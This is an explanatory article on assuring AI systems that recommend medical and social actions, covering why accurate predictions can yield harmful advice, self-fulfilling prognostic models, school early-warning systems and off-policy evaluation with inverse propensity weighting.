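# Assuring AI systems that recommend actions: why evidence for a good prediction is not enough

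## What a recommendation claims that a prediction does not

A predictive model estimates an unknown label or a future outcome from recorded facts about a case. Given a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, it might estimate a 12 percent chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A recommending system, which some writers call prescriptive, outputs an action, such as starting this patient on a statin, the common cholesterol-lowering drug. Similar software advises pilots to climb or descend and schools to offer a student extra help. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe and effective in its intended use. For the statin adviser, that would include evidence that patients treated on its advice have fewer heart attacks than they would otherwise have had, and that the side effects are tolerable.

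Much of the established practice for assuring medical AI developed around classifiers, predictive models that sort cases into categories such as diseased and healthy. Whoever recommends the statin claims that this patient will do better with the drug than without it, which a classifier's developer does not claim. The 12 percent figure can be exactly right whether or not that claim is true. In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) distinguish prediction from "counterfactual prediction", which estimates what would have happened had the world been different. They point out that an algorithm may identify the heart failure patients most likely to die within five years and still be no help in deciding whether a transplant would serve those patients better than drugs. The economist Susan Athey similarly warned in *Beyond prediction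 using big data for policy problems* (*Science*, 2017) that there are several gaps between making a prediction and making a decision.

### Validating a classifier

Google's algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, is a typical classifier. Its labels came from 54 ophthalmologists, who classified more than 120,000 images. Developers train such a model on some of the labeled cases and hold back the rest. They then run it on the held-out cases and compare its output with the labels, counting the diseased eyes it missed and the healthy eyes it flagged.

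Nearly every validation study reports two measures, AUC and calibration. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) interprets the AUC of 0.68 for LYFT, a score once proposed for allocating donor kidneys to the patients likely to gain the most years of life. In 32 percent of comparisons, LYFT predicted shorter survival for the patient who lived longer. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted stroke risk of 10 percent will have a stroke. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration, so evaluators need both measures.

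External validation tests a model's predictions on data from somewhere else. The American health-records company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals deployed it. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

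The tool did badly, but the method for testing it worked. Outside researchers could expose the problem because, by the time they looked, each patient either had or had not developed sepsis, and the records showed which. Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, states the underlying assumption that a disease exists independently of the diagnosis. A prediction of sepsis therefore has a right answer that somebody can look up.

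The data used to score a prediction may be flawed. Liu and colleagues describe a widely deployed algorithm for enrolling patients in extra care, which predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm looked fair when checked against costs, though it was not. Researchers discovered this by obtaining more direct measures of need and scoring the algorithm again.

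### Why advice has no answer key

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a statin to a sixty-year-old man. A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a given action. Over the next ten years this man has two, usually written Y(1) if he takes the drug and Y(0) if he does not, and the drug's benefit to him is the difference between them. If he takes it, Y(1) goes into his record and Y(0) becomes a counterfactual, a potential outcome under an action that nobody took. If he reaches seventy without a heart attack, the drug may have prevented one, or he might not have had one anyway, and his record would look the same in both cases. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) recounts that the statistician Paul Holland named this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

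Nobody can label old cases with the correct advice. Hüllermeier observes that there is no "ground-truth therapy plan" for a patient. Even if we treated the best plan as the true one, we could not verify it without knowing how the patient would have developed under every alternative. Doctors' past decisions are a poor substitute, since they were presumably not always the best available. A system that agrees with those decisions 95 percent of the time has shown that it can imitate doctors, but not that it recommends the best treatment.

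Evaluators can learn more from groups, by comparing patients who had a treatment with patients who did not. But these comparisons can be distorted by confounding, which arises when the reasons for choosing an action also affect the outcome. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from New Zealand, where researchers used the primary-care records of more than 400,000 people to predict cardiovascular disease over five years. For one woman who smokes and takes drugs for her blood pressure, the model's estimate is 11 percent. If her entry is changed so that she no longer takes the drugs, the estimate drops to 8 percent. This is not a reason to tell her to stop taking them. Doctors probably prescribed the drugs to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model left out and which raise cardiovascular risk on their own. Both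 figures may be good predictions for the two groups of women they describe, but they wrongly suggest that stopping the drugs would lower her risk.

To estimate a causal effect from records like these, an analyst has to assume that the recorded facts capture every reason that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome (unconfoundedness), and that doctors sometimes took each action for every kind of patient (overlap). If every patient with septic shock received antibiotics, the records hold no information about the effect of withholding them. An analyst can look for gaps in overlap, but the data cannot confirm unconfoundedness. Hernán and colleagues have their students compete to build the best predictive model, and they say that a similar contest for causal estimates is impossible because teams with different medical knowledge reach different answers, and often nothing in the data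 shows which is closest. Randomly assigning the treatment removes the confounding, but the result is still an average over a group and does not show what would happen to any one patient under each action.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Not every decision runs into this difficulty. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, while the second needs only a forecast. Write u for the payoff, a for the action and Y for the outcome, here rain. The effect of the action on the payoff then splits in two:

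du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the direct effect of the action. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y, because an umbrella is worth more in a downpour. The second term is the effect that the action has by changing the outcome, and calculating it requires a causal estimate, ∂Y/∂a. Carrying an umbrella does not change the rain, so the second term is zero for umbrellas. A rain dance can help a farmer only by bringing rain, so its first term is zero. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella still depends on knowing that umbrellas keep people dry, which is causal knowledge that everyone already has.

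A doctor prescribes a statin to change the outcome, so the decision depends on whether the drug works as well as on the patient's predicted risk. Other medical decisions depend mainly on a prediction, as the decision to carry an umbrella does. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of hip and knee replacement. Patients benefit from the operation over the rest of their lives, so those who die within the year go through the pain and expense for nothing. Using claims from 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, the researchers predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, which would have mixed its effects into the prediction. In their simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile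 procedures and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year.

Wang and colleagues reject the example because the analysis treats all patients at a given risk of death as if they would benefit equally, though some survivors have severe complications and some recover far more slowly than others. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They checked whether the riskiest patients had made more visits for joint pain or had more physical therapy and injections, and found no significant difference. But these measures reflect how much trouble the joints caused before surgery, and are only indirect evidence of how much surgery helped. Wang and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about joint replacement. Their broader claim that they have encountered no problem in which causal modelling is unnecessary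 for finding the best intervention is harder to accept.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, set out conditions under which a probability does settle the choice. A clinician chooses between surveillance (A) and aggressive treatment (B) for a patient who may be ill (1) or not (0). The clinician knows the welfare U that results from each combination, aggressive treatment is better for the ill and surveillance for the healthy, and the treatment does not affect whether the patient has the illness. The clinician should then choose B whenever the probability of illness exceeds

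p* = [U(A,0) − U(B,0)] / ([U(A,0) − U(B,0)] + [U(B,1) − U(A,1)])

The numerator is the harm of treating a healthy patient, and the last bracket is the gain from treating an ill one. In an example where surgery for a possibly malignant lump always removes the cancer, health without surgery might score 1, life after surgery 0.9 and untreated cancer 0. The threshold is then 0.1, so the surgeon should operate if the chance of malignancy is above 10 percent. Because the decision to operate does not affect whether the lump is already malignant, a forecast of malignancy is enough to make that decision once the scores are set.

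Even in this favorable case, average accuracy is only a rough guide to good decisions. If a model estimates a true risk of 20 percent as 60 percent, the error does no harm, because the surgeon operates either way. Estimating a true risk of 15 percent as 9 percent is a much smaller error, but it leads the surgeon to the wrong choice.

These conditions are easy to overlook. One of the applications that Dominitz and Manski list is an American guideline on preventing breast cancer, which recommends considering a drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk passes 1.66 percent. A preventive drug is meant to change whether the cancer occurs, which violates the condition that treatment does not affect the illness. One can still use the formula by reading the probability as the risk without the drug and including the drug's effect in the welfare figures, but that effect has to come from a causal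 study.

A prediction is enough when somebody already knows what the action does and that knowledge applies well enough to every case in question. Hernán and colleagues give the example of Go, where the rules determine what follows from each move. Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, defend purely predictive models on similar grounds. Their example is an intensive-care alarm for circulatory failure, where the path from alarm to treatment is short because physicians already know the patients' physiology and the appropriate treatments. A prediction can also be enough when the action is so effective that differences between people hardly matter. Liu and colleagues suggest this could be true of large cash grants to people on the verge of homelessness. But they also describe an American programme that assigned unemployed people to compulsory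 job services according to how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

### From a score to an automatic action

Systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to the user.

| Output | Medical example | What the user still contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease | The options, their effects and the cut-off |
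| Score with an action threshold | Offer a statin above 10 percent | Reasons to depart from the rule |
| Ranked options | Three blood-pressure drugs in order of expected benefit | The choice among them |
| Single recommendation | Start this drug at this dose | Acceptance or refusal |
| Automatic action | An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose | Nothing, unless someone interrupts it |

Hüllermeier mentions that a system can also recommend an unranked set of promising options, or abstain when the uncertainty is too great. Regulators have their own scales for grading how directive a recommendation is. Even a firm recommendation can have very little effect. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, a tool suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and caseworkers largely ignored it.

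A sceptic may object that the top row of the table describes no real case, because every prediction in use is already a recommendation. The idea is old in medicine, and van Geloven and colleagues quote a version from 1987, "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". The objection is mostly right, because a score that doctors consult before choosing a treatment is part of the choice. But a few predictions have other uses, such as helping a patient prepare psychologically for what is coming.

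The score therefore needs a different kind of assurance once someone attaches an action to it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each case, so "offer a statin to everyone whose risk exceeds 10 percent" is a policy. Liu and colleagues call a rule of this form a threshold decision policy. The choice of threshold involves a value judgement that no validation study of the model examines. As *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) explains, a 10 percent threshold for statins equates the benefit of treating one person who will have a cardiovascular event with the harm of treating nine who will not. Two clinics could use the same model, with the same AUC, and follow quite different policies because one set the threshold at 5 percent and the other at 20.

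The rule also makes a causal assumption, that the people above the threshold are the ones who benefit enough from treatment, but the score may not identify them well. British general practices use QRISK3 to support decisions on statins. The doctor needs to know a patient's risk without treatment, but QRISK3 estimates risk under the care of the time, because its developers did not account for statins that patients started during follow-up. As van Geloven and colleagues point out, someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later went on the drug.

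Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about prediction, reached much the same view in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, their study of bail decisions. They concluded that machine learning is valuable only when its users are clear about how predictions lead to decisions, specify the payoffs and construct unbiased counterfactuals. For the statin rule, the whole policy consists of the model, the cut-off, the drug and the doctors who apply or overrule the rule. Assuring it means comparing that whole policy with what patients would have received otherwise.

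Anyone who has to assure such a policy faces a series of questions, roughly in this order:

1. How can a prediction stay accurate while the advice drawn from it harms patients, as researchers have proved it can?
2. What can past records reveal about what the advice would have done?
3. What should a trial of the advice compare, and which outcomes should it measure?
4. How can designers stop hazardous advice, and what will the person who receives it do with it?
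5. How can a hospital monitor a system whose advice changes the data it is monitoring?
6. Would it be safer to supply predictions only and leave the advice out?
7. What do device regulators in the United States require?
8. What do regulators in Europe and elsewhere require?
9. Who is liable when a doctor follows bad advice, or refuses good advice?

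## Why an accurate prediction can produce harmful advice

Suppose a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to give it to fewer people. The centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, for whom the side effects seem worth bearing. Its researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get low predictions and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients most likely to benefit.

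This hypothetical case comes from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023). The reasoning it illustrates is common. For example, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Patients who have historically had poor care face a similar danger, because an accurate model predicts bad outcomes for them, and those outcomes follow if doctors respond by withholding an effective treatment.

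### Survival falls and the AUC rises

An invented example shows what happens to the usual measures of accuracy. A centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 62 percent survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 50 percent survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 percent without it. The model was trained on data from when the centre gave everyone radiotherapy, so it correctly predicts 62 percent survival for the slow group and 50 percent for the fast group. The new rule gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 55 percent.

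| | Slow-growing: survive / die | Fast-growing: survive / die | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old practice: treat everyone | 62 / 38 | 50 / 50 | 112 of 200 (56%) |
| New rule: treat only the slow group | 62 / 38 | 30 / 70 | 92 of 200 (46%) |

This model produces only two different scores, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours) and its specificity (the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones).

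Before: ½ × (62/112 + 50/88) = ½ × (0.554 + 0.568) ≈ 0.56

After: ½ × (62/92 + 70/108) = ½ × (0.674 + 0.648) ≈ 0.66

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises by 0.10. The model had ranked the fast group as more likely to die, and withdrawing their treatment made that ranking more accurate. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model performs better in practice than it did in development.

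A hospital might well reject a model with an AUC of 0.56. But a higher AUC would not rule out harm, because the proof does not depend on how well the model ranked patients in the old data.

### When a higher AUC is bad news

The proof covers a simple setting. Patients either get the treatment or do not, the outcome either happens or does not, and the model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. In the past, doctors treated everyone or no one. Under the new rule, they treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, which means that only one of the two groups gets the treatment. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new rule than under past practice. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

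The paper's main theorem is that a substantial set of models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is harmful whenever its rule withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting or gives treatment to a group that it hurts. A model is therefore always both if it leads a hospital that used to treat everyone to withhold a treatment that works from the patients with the worst outlook.

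Since past practice was uniform, the new rule can change the treatment of only one group. The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens, which happens if the worse-off group does even worse or the better-off group does even better. The AUC alone cannot distinguish these cases. Someone who also knows the past practice, and which patients the rule treats, can tell them apart:

| Whom the new rule treats | Past practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
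|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is an example of the first row, and a typical prevention programme is an example of the last. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a 30 percent risk of a heart attack and half have a 10 percent risk, and that the clinic starts giving the first group a drug that halves their risk. The share of patients who have a heart attack falls from 20 to 12.5 percent. The AUC, calculated as before, also falls, from about 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer, at 15 and 10 percent. A monitoring team that took the lower AUC as a sign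 that the model had deteriorated might shut down a programme that was preventing more than a third of heart attacks.

In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

Few hospitals fit the setting exactly. Doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and most models use many features, some of them continuous. If past treatment varied, a new rule can change the care of both groups at once, and the table no longer applies. The definition of harm also counts only the predicted outcome, so a rule that slightly reduced survival to avoid severe side effects would count as harmful even if patients wanted that trade. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave the more complicated settings to future work and recommend using the table only to work out afterwards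 whether an inadequately tested model did harm. Despite these limits, the AUC is still not evidence of safety, since one counterexample is enough to show that a model can keep a good AUC while its advice causes deaths.

### Calibration raises an alarm that recalibration silences

Calibration does better than the AUC in the radiotherapy case. The model predicts that 50 percent of the fast group will survive, and only 30 percent now do. The change in any group's outcome is the product of two differences:

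change in outcome = (new treatment − old treatment) × (outcome if treated − outcome if untreated)

Treatment is coded as 1 or 0. For the fast group, this gives (0 − 1) × (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.20, which is the 20-point error that a calibration check would find.

The second theorem follows from this equation. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, its predictions match both the old and the new outcomes, so the outcome must be unchanged in every group. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong. If the centre had stopped treating the slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 56 percent and calibration would have stayed perfect, but half the patients would have avoided the side effects of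 a treatment that did nothing for them.

Poor calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are better or worse off. The model in the successful heart-attack programme would also be poorly calibrated, with a predicted risk of 30 percent and an observed risk of 15 percent.

Updating the model, the usual remedy, would make the problem worse here. Refitted to the new records, the radiotherapy model would predict 30 percent survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct for patients who get no radiotherapy. But 30 percent is even further below the 55 percent cut-off, so the centre would keep withholding the treatment. At the next check, the model would have perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.66. The recent records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre would have no overlap between treated and untreated patients with which to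 discover the mistake. Updating a model on outcomes that its own use has altered is a form of performative prediction, and repeated retraining can compound the problem.

### A checklist that the radiotherapy model could pass

The American Joint Committee on Cancer has a checklist for deciding which risk models to endorse. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) argue that a model like the radiotherapy one could satisfy every item and still harm patients. The checklist allows models that ignore which treatments patients received. The centre's researchers could also meet its requirements to define the patient population and the time of prediction clearly, and to validate the model on outside data.

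In prospective validation, the most demanding test of accuracy, researchers follow new patients under a protocol fixed in advance. If doctors go on treating everyone during the study, the model will pass, because it learned from patients who had the same care. If doctors follow the model instead, patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, as it predicted. In this second case, the model still ranks patients correctly but is no longer well calibrated, as the later theorem implies, so *From algorithms to action* is only partly right to describe it as still accurate. A study that checked calibration would find the error, but researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, which is the accuracy of the ranking.

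The checklist is meant to make predictions dependable, and its critics agree that it does as long as treatment stays the same. However, the committee recommends these models for tailoring treatment to the patient, which means changing it. More data and more flexible algorithms do not solve this problem, which requires either causal evidence about what each treatment would do or a trial comparing care with and without the model.

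### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Researchers had encountered a related problem in the 1990s, in a project that Rich Caruana and colleagues made famous with a 2015 paper. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, whose rules people could read, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma in the data were in fact less likely to die, but Wang and colleagues explain that this was because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care, where better care reduced their risk. Sending these patients home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. The project's neural network was more accurate than its simpler models, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned similar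 patterns that nobody could see.

If a hospital had acted on the asthma rule, routine monitoring would have revealed the failure. Patients rated low-risk would have died at home, and the model's AUC and calibration would probably both have deteriorated. The radiotherapy model's AUC, by contrast, improves as the model does harm. Inspecting the model also helps less in the radiotherapy case. A doctor who sees a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia will suspect a mistake, but an oncologist who reads that fast-growing tumours shorten life will agree.

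### Knowing who will fail but not what would help

Accurate predictions can also lead to advice that does no harm and very little good. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024) consider a college official who wants students to return for a second year. In their simplest example, with numbers added here, a student returns only if he or she has enough time to study and knows enough calculus. Half the students have the time and half know the calculus, independently, so a quarter return. The official can offer each student either financial aid, which frees up time, or tutoring, which teaches the calculus. A returning student is worth 1 and each offer costs 0.2.

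Suppose the official has a perfect forecast of who will leave. It identifies three-quarters of the students, but not what each of them lacks. Tutoring all of them prevents only those who had the time but not the calculus from leaving, and they make up a quarter of all students. The net gain per student is 0.25 − (0.75 × 0.2) = 0.10.

Suppose the official has a calculus test instead of the forecast. Students who fail get tutoring, and half of them return because they already had the time. Students who pass get financial aid, which lets the half who lacked only time return. The net gain is 0.50 − (1 × 0.2) = 0.30. The test predicts who will leave less accurately than the forecast does, but it is three times as useful.

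The general theorem concerns an official who can make only one measurement. A forecast of the outcome is the best one to make only if a single action would bring about the good outcome for everyone, whatever their circumstances. Carrying an umbrella is roughly such an action. A longer version of the paper describes medical measurements that do identify the right action. For example, the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease can be a better reason to treat than a blood test.

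The theorem compares the forecast with the best possible measurement, which a college may be unable to make. It also assumes that the official knows exactly what each action does. A forecast can still be useful alongside a diagnostic test. In the example, an official with both would stop giving aid to students who were going to return anyway, which would raise the gain from 0.30 to 0.35. Replacing the forecast with a second test, of whether students have enough time, would raise the gain to 0.40.

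### Wisconsin's early-warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. It labeled students as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared its predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. The AUC was 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, against 83 percent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those at high risk.

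The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped students. The state assigned labels using a cut-off on a continuous score, so students just above and just below it were nearly identical except for their label. If a high-risk label leads to effective help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. The estimated jump was about 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12. The system may therefore have had no effect or a large one, since 5 points is roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. The estimate is based on 1,888 students near the cut-off and may not hold for those at much higher risk.

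Results from a randomized trial elsewhere, in 73 schools, are a little more encouraging. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the trial as evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absenteeism and course failure. But Perdomo and colleagues report that it found a small reduction in absenteeism after a year and no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. One year was also too short to show much about graduation.

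Wisconsin's schools may not have known what to do with the scores. The state advised them to attend to high-risk students first, but Liu and colleagues note that it did not prescribe how to act on a score or systematically record what schools did.

The scores also put students in a questionable order. Among students whose real chance of graduating on time was about 80 percent, white students scored around 0.35 and non-white students closer to 0.6. A low score means high risk, so a school working down the list would have reached the white students first, although both groups needed help equally. The statewide AUC of 0.80 does not show this difference between groups.

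Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state did not need individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, and five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Within a school, facts about individual students added little to the prediction. According to the researchers, the state could have achieved at least as much by choosing students by school and district. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Their argument relies on help working equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helps some of these students and financial aid helps others, choosing by school, like choosing by score, does not show which kind of help a student needs. The researchers also warn against applying their findings to very different places, such as New York City.

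### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that we should presume any "predictive optimization" system to be illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. They use the term for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make decisions about the person based on that prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight of the most consequential, including tools for setting bail, screening job applicants and deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They looked for seven flaws in each system and found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight.

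Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. One student may be likely to drop out because they plan to move to another city, and another because of poor grades. An intervention will help the first student much less. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes reoffending more likely. Other flaws of basing decisions on predictions include poor proxies for what the decision-maker cares about and the lack of any real way for people to contest a decision.

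The argument has weak points. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because they were consequential and widespread, so the survey cannot show how often the flaws cause serious damage. Much of the evidence is also circumstantial. They acknowledge that human judgment, which would otherwise guide these decisions, is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

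*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tested a related concern, that an arbitrary choice between models could decide an applicant's outcome. The researchers found no such effect. They add that their result addresses only one failure mode and does not resolve the rest of the critique, including the problem of poor proxies.

The abstract of the version published in 2024 makes the narrower claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". This is easier to defend than a presumption of illegitimacy, and it still supports requiring developers, rather than critics, to produce the evidence. That evidence can be hard to produce. In Wisconsin, after nearly a decade of predictions, researchers could not establish whether the system had helped. They also could not find out which kinds of help had worked, because there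 was no systematic record of what schools did for the students it flagged.

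## Estimating from past records what the advice would have done

Hospitals, unlike Wisconsin's schools, usually record what they did for each person. If a system recommends a drug that doctors already give to some patients, the records hold evidence about what would happen if doctors followed its advice. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy, here the doctors' own habits, to estimate how another policy, here the system's advice, would perform. It exposes no patient to untested advice, but the estimate can be badly wrong.

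### Stating the claim as a trial

To make the claim that a system improves outcomes testable, a developer has to specify an action, a comparator, a group of patients, a starting time and an outcome. For example, a developer might claim that giving a certain drug to every adult with a certain infection, starting on admission, leads to fewer deaths within 30 days than the current practice of giving it to some of them.

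Target trial emulation is a method for settling these details. The analyst writes the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer the question, then imitates that trial as closely as the records allow. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, list what the protocol should specify: eligibility, the strategies to compare, time zero, follow-up, outcomes, the effect to estimate and the analysis plan. They add that a protocol for an AI system must define both the model and the clinical action it triggers, since a sepsis alert, for example, does nothing for a patient until somebody responds to it.

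Fixing time zero prevents a common mistake that epidemiologists call immortal time bias. Suppose an analyst counts patients as treated if they received the drug at any time in their first three days. Someone who died after six hours, before a doctor could prescribe the drug, counts as untreated, while everyone in the treated group lived long enough to get it. The drug would appear to save lives even if it did nothing.

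Models that estimate a patient's risk under each option need the same care. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, call this "risk under intervention". Changing one entry in a predictive model and reading off the new risk can mislead because of confounding, as the New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk showed. Feuerriegel and colleagues add that quitting smoking also changes a patient's body mass index, so changing only the smoking entry in a diabetes model does not show what the risk would be after quitting.

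### A drug that appears to kill patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the infection, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors gave the drug to 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones.

| | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Mild | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
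| All | 170 of 500 (34%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

The drug cuts deaths by a third in both groups, yet the treated patients died more often because most of them were severely ill before treatment.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. The propensity score is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment, here 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. To estimate what would happen if doctors treated everyone, the analyst weights each treated patient by 1 divided by the propensity score. Each treated mild patient counts as five patients, since only one in five mild patients got the drug, and each treated severe patient counts as 1.25.

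Severe: 400 × 1.25 = 500 patients, 160 × 1.25 = 200 deaths

Mild: 100 × 5 = 500 patients, 10 × 5 = 50 deaths

Estimated mortality if everyone is treated: 250/1,000 = 25%

To see why this works in general, write X for the recorded characteristics, A for treatment (1 or 0), Y for the outcome and e(X) for the propensity score. If treatment depends on nothing else that affects the outcome, then

E[A × Y / e(X)] = E[e(X) × E(Y(1) | X) / e(X)] = E[Y(1)]

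Among patients with characteristics X, a share e(X) received the treatment, and their average outcome matches what the group's average would have been if everyone in it had been treated. Dividing by e(X) cancels the share and leaves the average outcome if everyone were treated.

Under past practice, 290 of the 1,000 patients died, or 29 percent, so treating everyone would have prevented 40 deaths. The same method gives an estimated mortality of 37.5 percent if doctors had treated no one. A developer could describe the benefit as 4 percentage points compared with past practice or 12.5 compared with treating no one, but only the smaller figure is relevant to deciding whether to change current practice. Even that figure assumes that doctors always follow the advice. If doctors in both groups accepted it for only half of the patients they would otherwise have left untreated, mortality would be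 27 percent.

Weighting also costs precision. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 100 × 5²) = 1,000,000 / 3,125 = 320

The 1,000 records carry about as much information as 320 patients who had all been treated. Evaluating a policy closer to what doctors already did loses less information. For a policy of treating only severe cases, the analyst could use 800 patients with a weight of 1.25 each, which gives an effective sample size of 800. The estimated mortality under this policy is 27.5 percent. The improvement is smaller, but the estimate is more precise.

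Now suppose the hospital had not recorded severity. Half the patients received the drug, so every propensity score is 0.5 and every treated patient gets a weight of 2. The estimate returns to 34 percent, and the advice looks harmful. The analyst could not detect the error from the calculation, and more records of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

### Patients whom doctors rarely treat

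The method also needs enough overlap between treated and untreated patients. If doctors had treated 99 percent of severe cases and 1 percent of mild ones, only five mild patients would have received the drug, each with a weight of 100. The effective sample size would fall to about 20. One death among those five would raise the estimated mortality from 20 to 30 percent.

If no mild patient had received the drug, anywhere from none to all of them might die on it. The analyst could therefore conclude only that treating everyone would result in mortality between 20 and 70 percent. Any narrower estimate would have to come from medical knowledge or a model's extrapolation.

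Extrapolation can produce dangerous advice. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to sepsis records and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The algorithm therefore had poor results for aggressive treatment and almost no examples of minimal treatment, and it rated minimal treatment higher.

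A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model of the outcome. Let m(X) be the model's prediction of a patient's risk of death if treated. The analyst averages these predictions over everyone and then corrects them using the errors observed among the treated:

estimate = average of [m(X) + A × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)]

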